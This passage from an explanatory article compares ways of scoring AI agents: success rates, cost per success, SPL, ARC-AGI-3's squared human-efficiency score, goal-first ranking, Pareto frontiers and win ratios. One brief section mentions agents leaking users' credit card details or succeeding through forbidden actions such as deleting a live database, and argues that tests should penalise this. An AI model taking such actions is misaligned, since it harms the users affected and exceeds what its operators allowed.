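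Retries are often not independent either. A success rate of 10% may mean that the agent solves any task one time in ten, or that it solves the same tenth of the tasks every time. In the second case, no number of retries will solve the other 90%. Failed attempts can also change the task, and outside a test nobody resets the environment between attempts.

Hansen and colleagues treat different versions of the same function as repetitions, for example versions with the lowest point in different places. The platform's main paper, also called *COCO* (2016), accepts these simulated restarts only if the versions can be treated as random repetitions. If one version is much harder than the others, it dominates the average, so Hansen and colleagues don't average runtimes across different functions. Most agent benchmarks consist of unlike tasks, so a pooled cost per success describes the whole collection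 and is a poor guide to retrying any one task.

Erol and colleagues estimate the success rate separately for each problem, from several attempts at it. If a model never succeeds on a problem, its cost-of-pass is infinite, so they also calculate the cost of using a human expert and take the lower of the two. On problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, the average cost was $2.03 with OpenAI's o3-mini and $15.33 with the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. For adding two-digit numbers, which both models could do, Llama-3.1-8B was more than 20 times cheaper than o3-mini.

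The number of steps per success also depends on when failed runs stop. If the first agent in the table gave up after 10 steps instead of 20, its score would fall from 15 to 12.5, below the second agent's 14. Hansen and colleagues note that this sensitivity can be seen as a flaw or as a merit, since knowing when to give up is part of solving problems efficiently. If the evaluator imposed the limit, however, readers may learn little about the agent from the result. Hansen and colleagues warn that the measure tends to be too pessimistic at or beyond such a limit if fewer than half the runs succeed.

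The estimate is unstable when successes are rare. In ten attempts, the second agent's cost per success is 14 if it succeeds once, 9 if it succeeds twice, and undefined if it never succeeds. Hansen and colleagues note that even 4 successes in 15 runs do not differ significantly from 0 in 15 at the 5% level.

### Success weighted by path length

SPL, the score Anderson and colleagues recommend for robot navigation, is 0 for every failed episode and lower for successful ones that include detours. The survey *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* also lists trajectory length, the average distance travelled across all episodes. A robot that never moves has the lowest possible trajectory length but an SPL of 0.

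SPL therefore removes the reward for stopping early, but efficiency can still outweigh success. A robot that reaches half its goals by the shortest routes has an SPL of 0.50, while one that reaches 90% of its goals by routes twice as long has 0.45.

Under SPL, guessing can score better than checking. Suppose a robot has taken the shortest route to a spot and is 60% sure that the spot is the goal. If it declares itself done there, its expected SPL is 0.60. If it could become 95% sure by looking around and coming back, but this doubled the length of its route, its expected SPL would fall to about 0.48. If the check made the route only 50% longer, its expected SPL would rise to about 0.63. Whether checking improves the score thus depends on the length of the detour, even when users would gladly wait for the right answer.

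Anderson and colleagues call SPL "a rather stringent measure" and expect 0.5 to be a good result in complex environments the robot has never seen. They suggest testing people on the same routes to find out what a good score is. They also list other measures to report with SPL, including the final distance to the goal, the number of collisions, and the time and energy used.

A score can use the number of actions instead of distance, or it can use time, as *Success Weighted by Completion Time* proposes. Either version still trades off success against speed because it multiplies the two.

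### Success rate divided by turns

Fan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Interactive Reasoning in Large Language Models*, combine success and speed by division. Their benchmark has 474 games, each at five levels of difficulty. The model learns the rules, asks questions about a hidden object such as a sequence or a graph, and submits an answer when it thinks it knows enough. A wrong answer or a format error ends the game at once. The efficiency score is

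efficiency = success rate in percent / average turns in solved games

| Model | Success rate | Turns per solved game | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-pro | 74.21% | 6.77 | 10.96 |
| GPT-5.4 | 49.17% | 7.92 | 6.21 |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 44.08% | 7.36 | 5.99 |
| Claude-4.5 | 73.63% | 12.93 | 5.69 |

Claude-4.5 has the second-highest success rate of the seven models tested but ranks fifth on efficiency. GPT-5.4 ranks above it on efficiency, even though its success rate is 24 percentage points lower. Gemini-3.1-pro leads on all three measures, so it ranks first however they are combined.

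Lost games reduce the success rate, but their length doesn't enter the formula. The inverse of the score is the average number of turns divided by the success rate, which is about 16.1 for GPT-5.4 and 17.6 for Claude-4.5. This equals the expected number of turns per success if failures last as long as successes. But GPT-5.4 loses about one game for each one it wins, while Claude-4.5 loses about one for every three it wins, so longer failures add more to GPT-5.4's turns per success. If lost games lasted more than about 7.4 turns for both models, Claude-4.5 would need fewer turns per success.

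The score can fall when an agent solves more tasks. An agent that solves 40 of 100 tasks in 5 turns each scores 8. If it learns to solve another 30 harder tasks in 20 turns each, its success rate rises to 70%, but its average length rises to 11.4 turns and its score drops to about 6.1. Solving an extra task lowers the score if it takes more than about twice the agent's current average number of turns. This happens partly because the score averages turns only over solved tasks.

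Partial credit allows another combination. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DYNAREV*, test web agents on 181 tasks in which the user changes the request along the way. They multiply the share of requirements the agent meets by the share of the budget it has left, then average over tasks:

efficiency = average of q × (1 − c / B)

Here q is the share of requirements met, c is the cost of the run, and B is the largest cost considered. If cost is measured in steps and B is 100, an agent that stops immediately without meeting any requirements scores 0. An agent that meets half the requirements in 5 steps scores 0.475, which is higher than the 0.45 for an agent that meets all of them in 55 steps.

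The published results contain a similar reversal. GPT-6.1-Sol completed 28.2% of the tasks, the lowest share of the five models, and Claude-Opus-5-5 completed 36.5%. But GPT-6.1-Sol scores higher on step efficiency, 0.477 to 0.448, because it averaged 24.9 steps per task and Claude-Opus-5-5 averaged 43.8. Claude-Opus-5-5 scores higher on token efficiency, 0.596 to 0.554.

### The ARC-AGI-3 formula

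ARC-AGI-3 compares agents with people. It consists of 135 small video games, and the player has to work out the rules and the goal of each without instructions. The games have at least six levels each, which the player must complete in order. The benchmark's technical report, the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), names SPL as the inspiration for its score, relative human action efficiency. The score replaces the shortest route with a human action count and squares the ratio:

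level score = (human actions / agent's actions)²

An agent that finishes a level in twice as many actions as the human baseline scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. These scores are the square of the ratio of human to agent actions. Squaring is meant to separate near-human play from brute force, since the unsquared ratio would give half credit for twice the actions. An unfinished level scores 0.

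ARC Prize caps each level score at 115% so that a shortcut on one level can't dominate the result. The technical report's text gives the same maximum, but its equation squares the cap along with the ratio, which would allow scores up to 132%. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) restates the formula with the cap outside the square, which matches the report's text.

The score for a game is the average of its level scores, weighted by level number. In the technical report's five-level examples, the first level has a weight of 1/15 and the fifth a weight of 5/15. The first level is a tutorial that an agent can sometimes pass by chance. A second cap limits the game score to the total weight of the completed levels. The final score is the average over all games.

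Under these rules, an agent that completes fewer levels can still rank higher. An agent that completes two of five levels at human efficiency scores (1 + 2)/15, or 20%, while one that completes all five with 2.3 times the human actions scores 1/2.3², or 19%. Without the squaring, the second agent would score 43%. The two agents tie when the second uses about 2.24 times the human actions.

Failed attempts at a level can also lower the score for that level. According to *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026), an agent can restart the current level at any time, but the restart counts as an action. If the human baseline is 10 actions and an agent wastes 30, restarts and then finishes in 10, it has used 41 actions and scores 6%. An agent that never finishes the level gets the same score whether it gives up at once or after 500 actions.

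### The human baseline and the cutoff

The baseline comes from members of the public who played each game for the first time. When the benchmark launched in March 2026, the baseline was the second-best of ten players and a level score could not exceed 100%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The foundation then changed both rules. The baseline is now the median player among those who completed each level, and the cap is 115%, according to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*.

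Two problems led to the change. On at least one level, an early choice made without enough information could rule out the best route, so a tight baseline lowered the scores of unlucky players. Under the old cap, a player who beat the baseline by a wide margin on every level but one would still score below 100%. The new rules raised scores by about half a percentage point for both people and AI.

The median can still depend on very few people. When the number of players is even, the baseline is the slower of the middle two. Only 2 of 12 players finished the game sp80, so the baseline for the last of its six levels is the slower of those two. That level also carries the most weight, 6/21 of the game's total.

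The claim that people can solve 100% of the games means that at least two people finished each game, not that a typical player would score 100%. In the 25 public games, participants finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. The Decoder warned that people and machines were not being measured on the same scale.

The official tests stop an agent on any level where it has used five times the human median number of actions. This can greatly lower its score, because an agent that fails to finish a level can't reach the later ones, which carry more weight. Suppose an agent would need six times the human median on level 2 of five and would match it on the rest. It would score 87% without the cutoff, but 7% if the cutoff ends its game on level 2. The technical report calls the effect on scores negligible because a level finished at five times the human median scores only 4%, but that reasoning leaves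 out the later levels the agent can't reach.

### From below 1% to 99.9%

At launch, the four leading models scored below 1% under the original rules. The Decoder reported 0.37% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 0.26% for GPT-5.4, 0.25% for Opus 4.6 and 0.00% for Grok-4.20. The April 20 version of the technical report, which uses the median baseline, lists 0.40% for Gemini, 0.20% for GPT-5.4, 0.50% for Opus 4.6 and 0.10% for Grok. GPT-5.4's score fell even though the new rules are more lenient, so the rules can't be the only difference between the two lists.

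Scores this low give little information about how an agent plays, or even whether it can usually finish a first level. An agent gets about 0.4% if it finishes only the first of five levels in every game, using four times as many actions as a human. Another agent gets the same score if it finishes that level at human efficiency in one game out of 16 and finishes no levels in the others.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra later scored far higher. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives its best results on the 55 games reserved for testing commercial models, with two different harnesses:

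| Harness | What the model keeps between moves | Best score | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Notes it chooses to write | 62.7% | $26,098 |
| Provider Adapter | Its hidden reasoning, with long conversations condensed | 99.9% | $18,817 |

The model, the games and the scoring rule were the same, so the score measures the model together with its harness. The harness affected the score more than the reasoning setting did. With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even on its lowest reasoning setting, well above its best result with the Standard harness. ARC Prize now reports results from both harnesses, using the Standard harness to compare models under identical conditions and the Provider Adapter to show what a model can do with the memory features its maker designed for it.

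At this level, the caps hide most further progress, so an even more efficient model would score almost no higher. In a run with the Provider Adapter that scored 98.6%, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Without the cap, finishing a level in half the baseline number of actions would score 400%, but with it the level scores 115%, and no game can score above 100%.

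The score also leaves out the cost of the agent's computation. The Provider Adapter run cost about $342 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. An agent can therefore need fewer actions than a person and still cost much more.

For capable agents, the score depends mainly on how many levels they finish. ARC Prize found that leading models usually play at about human efficiency once they understand a game, though it had expected AI to need many more actions than people even on games it could solve. The pattern was similar for Banwait's agent, which runs an openly available model on a single graphics processor. In one run on the 25 public games, it completed 143 of 183 levels, and its median action count was 0.77 times the human baseline. It scored only 59.4%, and Banwait attributes 72% of the lost score to games in which the agent got stuck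 because it had misread the screen.

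## Which metric should come first

Yang and colleagues usually put the goal metric first when they compare models because, they say, weak models exit early. The strict form of this rule, goal-first ordering, ranks models by the goal metric and uses the policy metric only to break ties. In the cave tasks, it puts GPT-4-Turbo back above DeepSeek-MoE-16B, correcting the ranking given by the cumulative gap. But goal-first ordering also has weaknesses, and other rules can handle the same cases.

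### The case for goal-first ordering

If an early exit can improve an agent's policy metric but not its goal metric, the goal metric is more trustworthy whenever the two disagree and should take priority.

The premise about the policy metric is true in AQA-Bench, but only because the evaluator penalizes an agent little or not at all for the steps it never takes. Carry-forward scoring removes most of the advantage of stopping early. Early exits are therefore a reason to fix the cumulative gap, but once it is fixed, they are not much of a reason to rank it second. A simpler reason still applies, since most users want the task done and quick progress towards an unfinished result doesn't help them much.

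The premise about the goal metric holds for Err_min and G_min because neither can get worse as a run continues. It fails if the evaluator scores the last answer instead of the best one. Agent D in the small guessing game would then have scored better by stopping after its first guess, which was its best. The premise also fails when the right outcome is to change nothing. On the airline tasks of τ-bench, ranking by the goal metric first would put the agent that does nothing above the working agent built on GPT-4o.

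Even where both premises hold, they don't fully justify a strict order, because they concern only runs that ended early, while the order also applies to two agents that both finished. AQA-Bench makes a narrower claim in the captions of its results tables, that goal metrics are more informative than policy metrics for models with poor goal scores. That claim would fit a rule that counts efficiency only once the goal score is good enough.

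### Ties let early exits back in

When goal scores tie, the policy metric determines the ranking, and early exits distort that metric as much as before. In the hard version of Coin, Llama2-7B-chat and DeepSeek-LLM-7B both have a goal error of 0.49. DeepSeek-LLM-7B ranks higher because its cumulative gap is 1.98, compared with 14.77 for Llama2-7B-chat.

Llama2-7B-chat's total is consistent with a full run of 30 guesses, while DeepSeek-LLM-7B's is consistent with only two to four. DeepSeek-LLM-7B's guesses came no closer to the target, so it wins the tie-break by stopping sooner. In the hard version of GuessNum, it also beats Llama2-70B-chat, a model ten times larger, on the same tie-break (6.42 versus 14.77).

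With carry-forward scoring, DeepSeek-LLM-7B's gap would count for all 30 steps in Coin, so its total would also be about 14.77 and the two models would tie on both metrics. Even if the goal metric comes first, the policy metric must therefore still penalize missing steps.

Rounding can also create ties. Rounded to two decimals, goal errors of 0.486 and 0.494 are tied, but 0.494 and 0.496 are not, although they are closer together. The number of decimals therefore partly determines how often efficiency counts.

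### Small differences in the goal metric

Under goal-first ordering, even a tiny difference in the goal metric outweighs any difference in efficiency. In the easy version of CaveDFS, Gemini-Pro left 22% of the caves unvisited and GPT-4-Turbo left 23%, so Gemini-Pro ranks higher even though its cumulative gap is 41% larger (5.11 against 3.62). When Yang and colleagues ran GPT-4-Turbo four times on the same test cases, its share of unvisited caves ranged from about 23.0% to 24.5%. Chance can therefore move the score by more than the difference that decides this ranking.

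GPT-4-Turbo's lower cumulative gap also partly reflects early termination rather than efficiency. If all its unfinished runs had lasted 20 steps, the total would have been at least 20 × 0.23, or 4.6.

The problem is worse on small benchmarks. In *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, Srinivasan and Menzies (2026) reanalysed 34 runs by software agents from a public leaderboard, on 48 tasks common to all of them. The most accurate run cost $170.78. Another cost $34.16 and solved seven fewer tasks, a difference of 14.6 percentage points that could still be due to chance.

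Simple arithmetic explains part of this. Suppose two agents get different results on m tasks, and the same agent does better on all of them. If the agents were equally good, a split this one-sided would occur with probability

2 × (1/2)^m

If one agent solves every task the other solves plus five more, the p-value for the difference is 6.25%. With six more, it is 3.1%. An agent therefore has to be at least six tasks ahead to pass the usual 5% threshold, which on 48 tasks is a lead of 12.5 percentage points. It usually needs a larger lead, because each agent solves some tasks that the other fails. Srinivasan and Menzies estimate that a true difference of 20.7 points would be needed for an 80% chance of detecting it.

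An unproven difference in accuracy may still be real and large. The data were sufficient to show that two runs' accuracies were within 10 points of each other for only 4.8% of pairs. The expensive agent may well be better, but under strict goal-first ordering it would rank first even if it completed only one more task.

### A tolerance can produce cycles

An obvious remedy is to treat goal scores as tied when they differ by no more than a set tolerance. Suppose the tolerance is 0.03 and three agents have these scores, with lower being better in both columns:

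| Agent | Goal error | Cumulative gap |
|---|---|---|
| R | 0.10 | 9 |
| S | 0.12 | 6 |
| T | 0.14 | 3 |

R and S are within the tolerance, so S beats R on efficiency. S and T are also within the tolerance, so T beats S on efficiency. But R and T differ by 0.04, which exceeds the tolerance, so R beats T on the goal metric. Each agent beats one of the others and loses to the other, so the rule produces no ranking.

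The evaluator can avoid the cycle by comparing every agent only with the one that has the best goal score. T is then too far behind R to qualify, and S wins because it is more efficient than R. But if R is removed, S has the best goal score, T is within the tolerance, and T wins. Whether S or T ranks higher thus depends on whether a third agent is included. Srinivasan and Menzies use a rule of this kind to judge methods for choosing an agent. They count a choice as good if the data can't distinguish the chosen agent's accuracy from that of the best agent within budget.

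Fixed bands also prevent cycles. If goal errors from 0.10 to just under 0.13 form one band and those from 0.13 to just under 0.16 form the next, the order is S, R, T. The drawback, as with rounding, is that two nearly equal agents can fall on different sides of a boundary.

### A minimum goal score

Another rule sets a minimum goal score and ranks the agents that meet it by efficiency. This suits tasks where exceeding the minimum has no use. If a robot only has to stop close enough to a shelf to reach it, an extra centimetre of accuracy doesn't justify another minute of driving. The rule can't produce cycles in the ranking, and it excludes the worst early exits. With a maximum goal error of 0.10, seven of the 13 models would qualify in the hard version of Coin, but DeepSeek-LLM-7B would not.

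However, the minimum can create a new reason to stop early. Suppose eight nodes lie in a line, and an agent starts at one end and must visit at least three quarters of them. An agent that stops after visiting six has a cumulative gap of 2.50. One that visits all eight has a gap of 2.63, so it ranks lower even though it finishes the task. Carry-forward scoring over 20 steps raises the first agent's total to 6.25, which ranks the agent that finishes higher.

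A buyer with a fixed budget may prefer to reverse the roles of the two metrics, first screening agents by efficiency and then using the goal metric to choose among those that pass. Srinivasan and Menzies do this by capping the cost of running an agent and looking for the most accurate agent under the cap.

### A weighted sum

A weighted sum multiplies one metric by a weight and adds it to the other. It always produces a ranking, and it requires the evaluator to state how much worse a result they would accept for a given gain in efficiency. Goal-first ordering instead implies that no gain in efficiency can make up for even a slightly worse result.

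The more accurate of the two software agents cost $136.62 more and solved seven more tasks, or about $19.50 for each extra task. If its lead is real, it is the better choice for a company that values a solved task at more than that.

The rate is harder to choose for abstract metrics. Suppose the score for R, S and T is

goal error + w × cumulative gap

R has the lowest (best) score if w is below 1/150, and T has the lowest if w is above it. At exactly 1/150 all three tie, so S never has the lowest score alone. A guessing game gives no basis for choosing between 1/100 and 1/200 as the rate.

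The sum also has the flaws of the metrics it combines. In CaveBFS, DeepSeek-MoE-16B has a better total than GPT-4-Turbo if w is above about 0.15, even though DeepSeek-MoE-16B left most of the caves unvisited.

### The Pareto frontier

The evaluator can also report the Pareto frontier and leave the choice to the reader. An agent is on the frontier if no other agent is at least as good on both metrics and better on one. R, S and T are all on the frontier, because switching from any one of them to another improves one metric and worsens the other. An agent with a goal error of 0.13 and a cumulative gap of 7 would be off the frontier, because S is better on both metrics.

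This method needs no tolerance and no exchange rate, and it shows which agents nobody has a reason to choose on these metrics. But it doesn't remove agents that look efficient because they stopped. The frontier for the easy version of CaveBFS contains three models:

| Model | Caves unvisited | Cumulative gap | Gap with missing steps filled in |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 0.89 | 2.81 | at least 17.8 |
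| Llama2-7B-chat | 0.76 | 5.66 | at least 15.2 |
| Gemini-Pro | 0.10 | 7.97 | at most 10.0 |

Two of the three models left more than three quarters of the caves unvisited. The last column gives the limits that follow from 20 steps and the published averages. With carry-forward scoring, Gemini-Pro beats the other two models on both metrics, so those two are no longer on the frontier.

### Cost and accuracy on leaderboards

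Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) made an influential argument for frontiers in *AI Agents That Matter*, which first appeared in 2024. At the time, researchers ranked coding agents almost entirely by accuracy. The paper compared three agents that used elaborate planning or debugging methods against simpler strategies on 164 short programming problems. One simpler strategy, called warming, ran a model up to five times, with a little more randomness each time, until its code passed the example tests.

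The best elaborate agent was not significantly more accurate than warming. Two of the three elaborate agents cost over 50% more than warming, and the third cost over 50 times more. Agents with similar accuracy could differ in cost by almost a factor of 100, yet none of the papers that introduced the elaborate agents reported cost as a main result. Those agents used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the figures are out of date.

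The same paper also optimised accuracy and cost together on a test in which agents search Wikipedia. Choosing which worked examples to include in the prompt reduced running costs by 53% for GPT-3.5 and 41% for Llama-3-70B, with similar accuracy. The savings covered the cost of searching for good examples after about 1,350 tasks.

Some later leaderboards report both metrics. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), whose data Srinivasan and Menzies reanalysed, plots accuracy against cost for nine benchmarks. The most expensive model was on the accuracy-cost frontier in only one of them. On a web navigation test, two combinations of model and harness cost $171 and $1,577, although their accuracy differed by only two percentage points.

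The leaderboard's frontier always includes doing nothing as a baseline, with zero accuracy and zero cost, because a buyer can choose not to use an agent. The frontier also assumes that a buyer can split tasks between agents, for example 30% to one and 70% to another. That works for a large stream of similar tasks but not for a single important one.

Costs are hard to compare because published figures can contain errors and token prices change. Srinivasan and Menzies recalculated costs from the token records, and for the typical run the result matched the published cost. But one published figure was 11.7 times too high, apparently because the software had counted some tokens twice, and the published costs of 16 runs of OpenAI's o3 were five times what they would be at later prices. Publishing token counts lets readers recalculate the cost when prices change.

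Other leaderboards still make such comparisons difficult. According to *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026), the leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line agents, lacks the detail needed to track the cost of each run. *A Survey on Evaluation of LLM-based Agents* (Yehudai, Eden and colleagues, 2026) found that evaluations still often overlook cost.

### The win ratio in medicine

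Medical researchers face a similar question when a trial has several outcomes of different severity. The traditional method counts only each patient's first event. In EMPEROR-Preserved, a trial of a heart failure drug, this method counted a hospital stay the same as a death and ignored about three in ten of the deaths from heart disease, because those patients had already had a hospital stay counted.

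*The win ratio in cardiology trials* (Pocock, Gregson and colleagues, 2024) describes an alternative that Pocock and others introduced in 2012. Researchers compare every patient on the new treatment with every patient in the control group, starting with the most serious outcome. If one died earlier, the other wins. If neither died while both were in follow-up, the patient who stayed out of hospital longer wins, and if neither went to hospital, the pair is tied. The win ratio is the treatment group's wins divided by its losses. In PARTNER, a trial of a heart valve inserted through a blood vessel, it was 1.87, and only 11.7% of pairs were tied.

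*The win ratio* (Wang, Ariti and colleagues, 2011) presents an earlier version, in which researchers first match patients with similar risks. With agents the match can be exact, because two agents can attempt the same task. If only one solves it, that agent wins. If both solve it, the one that took fewer steps wins, and if both fail, they tie. This rule avoids the problem with ties in Coin because an agent gains nothing by failing quickly.

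But comparing agents goal-first on each task doesn't guarantee that the agent that solves more tasks wins overall. Suppose agent U solves all of 100 tasks, while agent V solves 60 but takes one step fewer on each of them. V wins those 60 comparisons and U wins the other 40, so V has a win ratio of 1.5 even though U solved 40 more tasks. In *Fallacies of Using the Win Ratio in Cardiovascular Trials*, Ajufo, Nayak and Mehra (2023) make the same objection to comparing patients this way, because the method gives every level of the hierarchy equal weight.

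They also object that the win ratio ignores ties. If two agents both fail 96 of 100 tasks, and one solves three of the remaining four while the other solves the fourth, the win ratio is 3, although the agents differ on only four tasks. Pocock and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting the win difference, the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses, which is only two percentage points in this example.

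Calculating the win difference at each level shows which outcome produced the result. In TRILUMINATE, another trial of a heart valve treatment, the difference was 0.8 points for death or valve surgery, −3.0 for hospital stays and 14.4 for a questionnaire about the patients' health. The overall win ratio of 1.48 came almost entirely from the questionnaire, the least serious outcome, and the patients knew which treatment they had received when they answered it. For U and V, the same breakdown would show U ahead by 40 points on success and V ahead by 60 on speed.

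Win ratios can also form cycles, as comparisons of step counts did for agents X, Y and Z. Demler and Győrffy‐Kerekes (2026), in *Long Run Non‐Transitivity of Win Ratio and How to Rule It Out*, give an example with three possible distributions of outcomes, which can be read as years of survival:

| Treatment | Survival | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 years for 60% of patients, 5 years for 40% | 3.2 years |
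| B | 1 year for 30%, 4 years for 70% | 3.1 years |
| C | 3 years for everyone | 3.0 years |

A patient on treatment A outlives one on B in 58% of pairs, a patient on B outlives one on C in 70%, and a patient on C outlives one on A in 60%. More patients wouldn't remove this cycle, because it comes from the survival distributions. Comparing averages would give the order A, B, C. Comparing agents only on whether they solve each task can't produce a cycle either, because one agent's wins minus its losses against another then equal the difference in the number of tasks they solved.

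### Matching the order to the purpose

Xuan and colleagues argue that an evaluation should fit the claim it is meant to support. Which metric should come first therefore depends on what the evaluator wants to know.

When an agent can take irreversible actions, such as deleting data or spending money, serious harm should come before both metrics. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* points out that tests of web agents give a score of 0 both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks a user's credit card details. Yehudai and colleagues want future tests to penalise agents that succeed through forbidden actions, such as deleting a company's live database. But ranking agents by harm alone would favour one that does nothing. Setting a limit on harm and using the goal metric to rank the agents that stay within it avoids this problem.

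Efficiency should come last here, because some of the extra steps may be checks. On three of the leaderboard's benchmarks, agents that checked their results were 13% to 87% more likely to succeed, although this doesn't prove that the checks caused the success. Reliability matters more than average success. Yehudai and colleagues describe pass^k, the share of tasks an agent solves in all of k separate runs. An agent with an independent 90% chance of success in each run would solve a task eight times in a row only 43% of the time.

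Cost per success can come first when retries are cheap and a program can reliably tell at once whether an answer is right, because a quick failure then does little harm. The goal metric alone would mostly measure how many attempts the agent was given. *AI Agents That Matter* cites AlphaCode, a programming system whose success rate rose from almost zero with a single attempt to over 15% with 1,000 retries and over 30% with a million.

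Reliable checks also allow a buyer to start with a cheap model and use a more expensive one only after a failure. In the paper's programming test, this strategy was more accurate than one of the elaborate agents at less than half the cost.

A researcher who asks how quickly agents learn an unfamiliar game, as ARC-AGI-3 does, needs the policy metric as the main result. If the goal metric came first, even a slight difference in final scores would decide the ranking, regardless of how quickly the agents learned. The researcher can give every agent the same number of steps and plot the average gap after each one, carrying forward the last gap of any run that stops early. The plot shows how fast an agent improves and where it gets stuck.

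*AI Agents That Matter* argues that dollar cost is a good efficiency measure for buyers, who pay current prices, but not for researchers, whose measurements shouldn't change whenever a provider changes its prices.

**Tasks that nearly all agents solve.** When almost every agent reaches the goal, the goal metric can't separate them, and efficiency provides most of the information. In the easy version of GuessNum, four models have a goal error of 0.00, but their cumulative gaps range from 0.50 to 0.69. Early exits can have little effect on these totals, because a model that stops next to the target leaves almost no gap to carry forward. The small difference between the two best models is repeatable. In four runs on the same test cases, GPT-4-Turbo's cumulative gap was 0.496 every time, while GPT-3.5-Turbo's ranged from 0.510 to 0.517.
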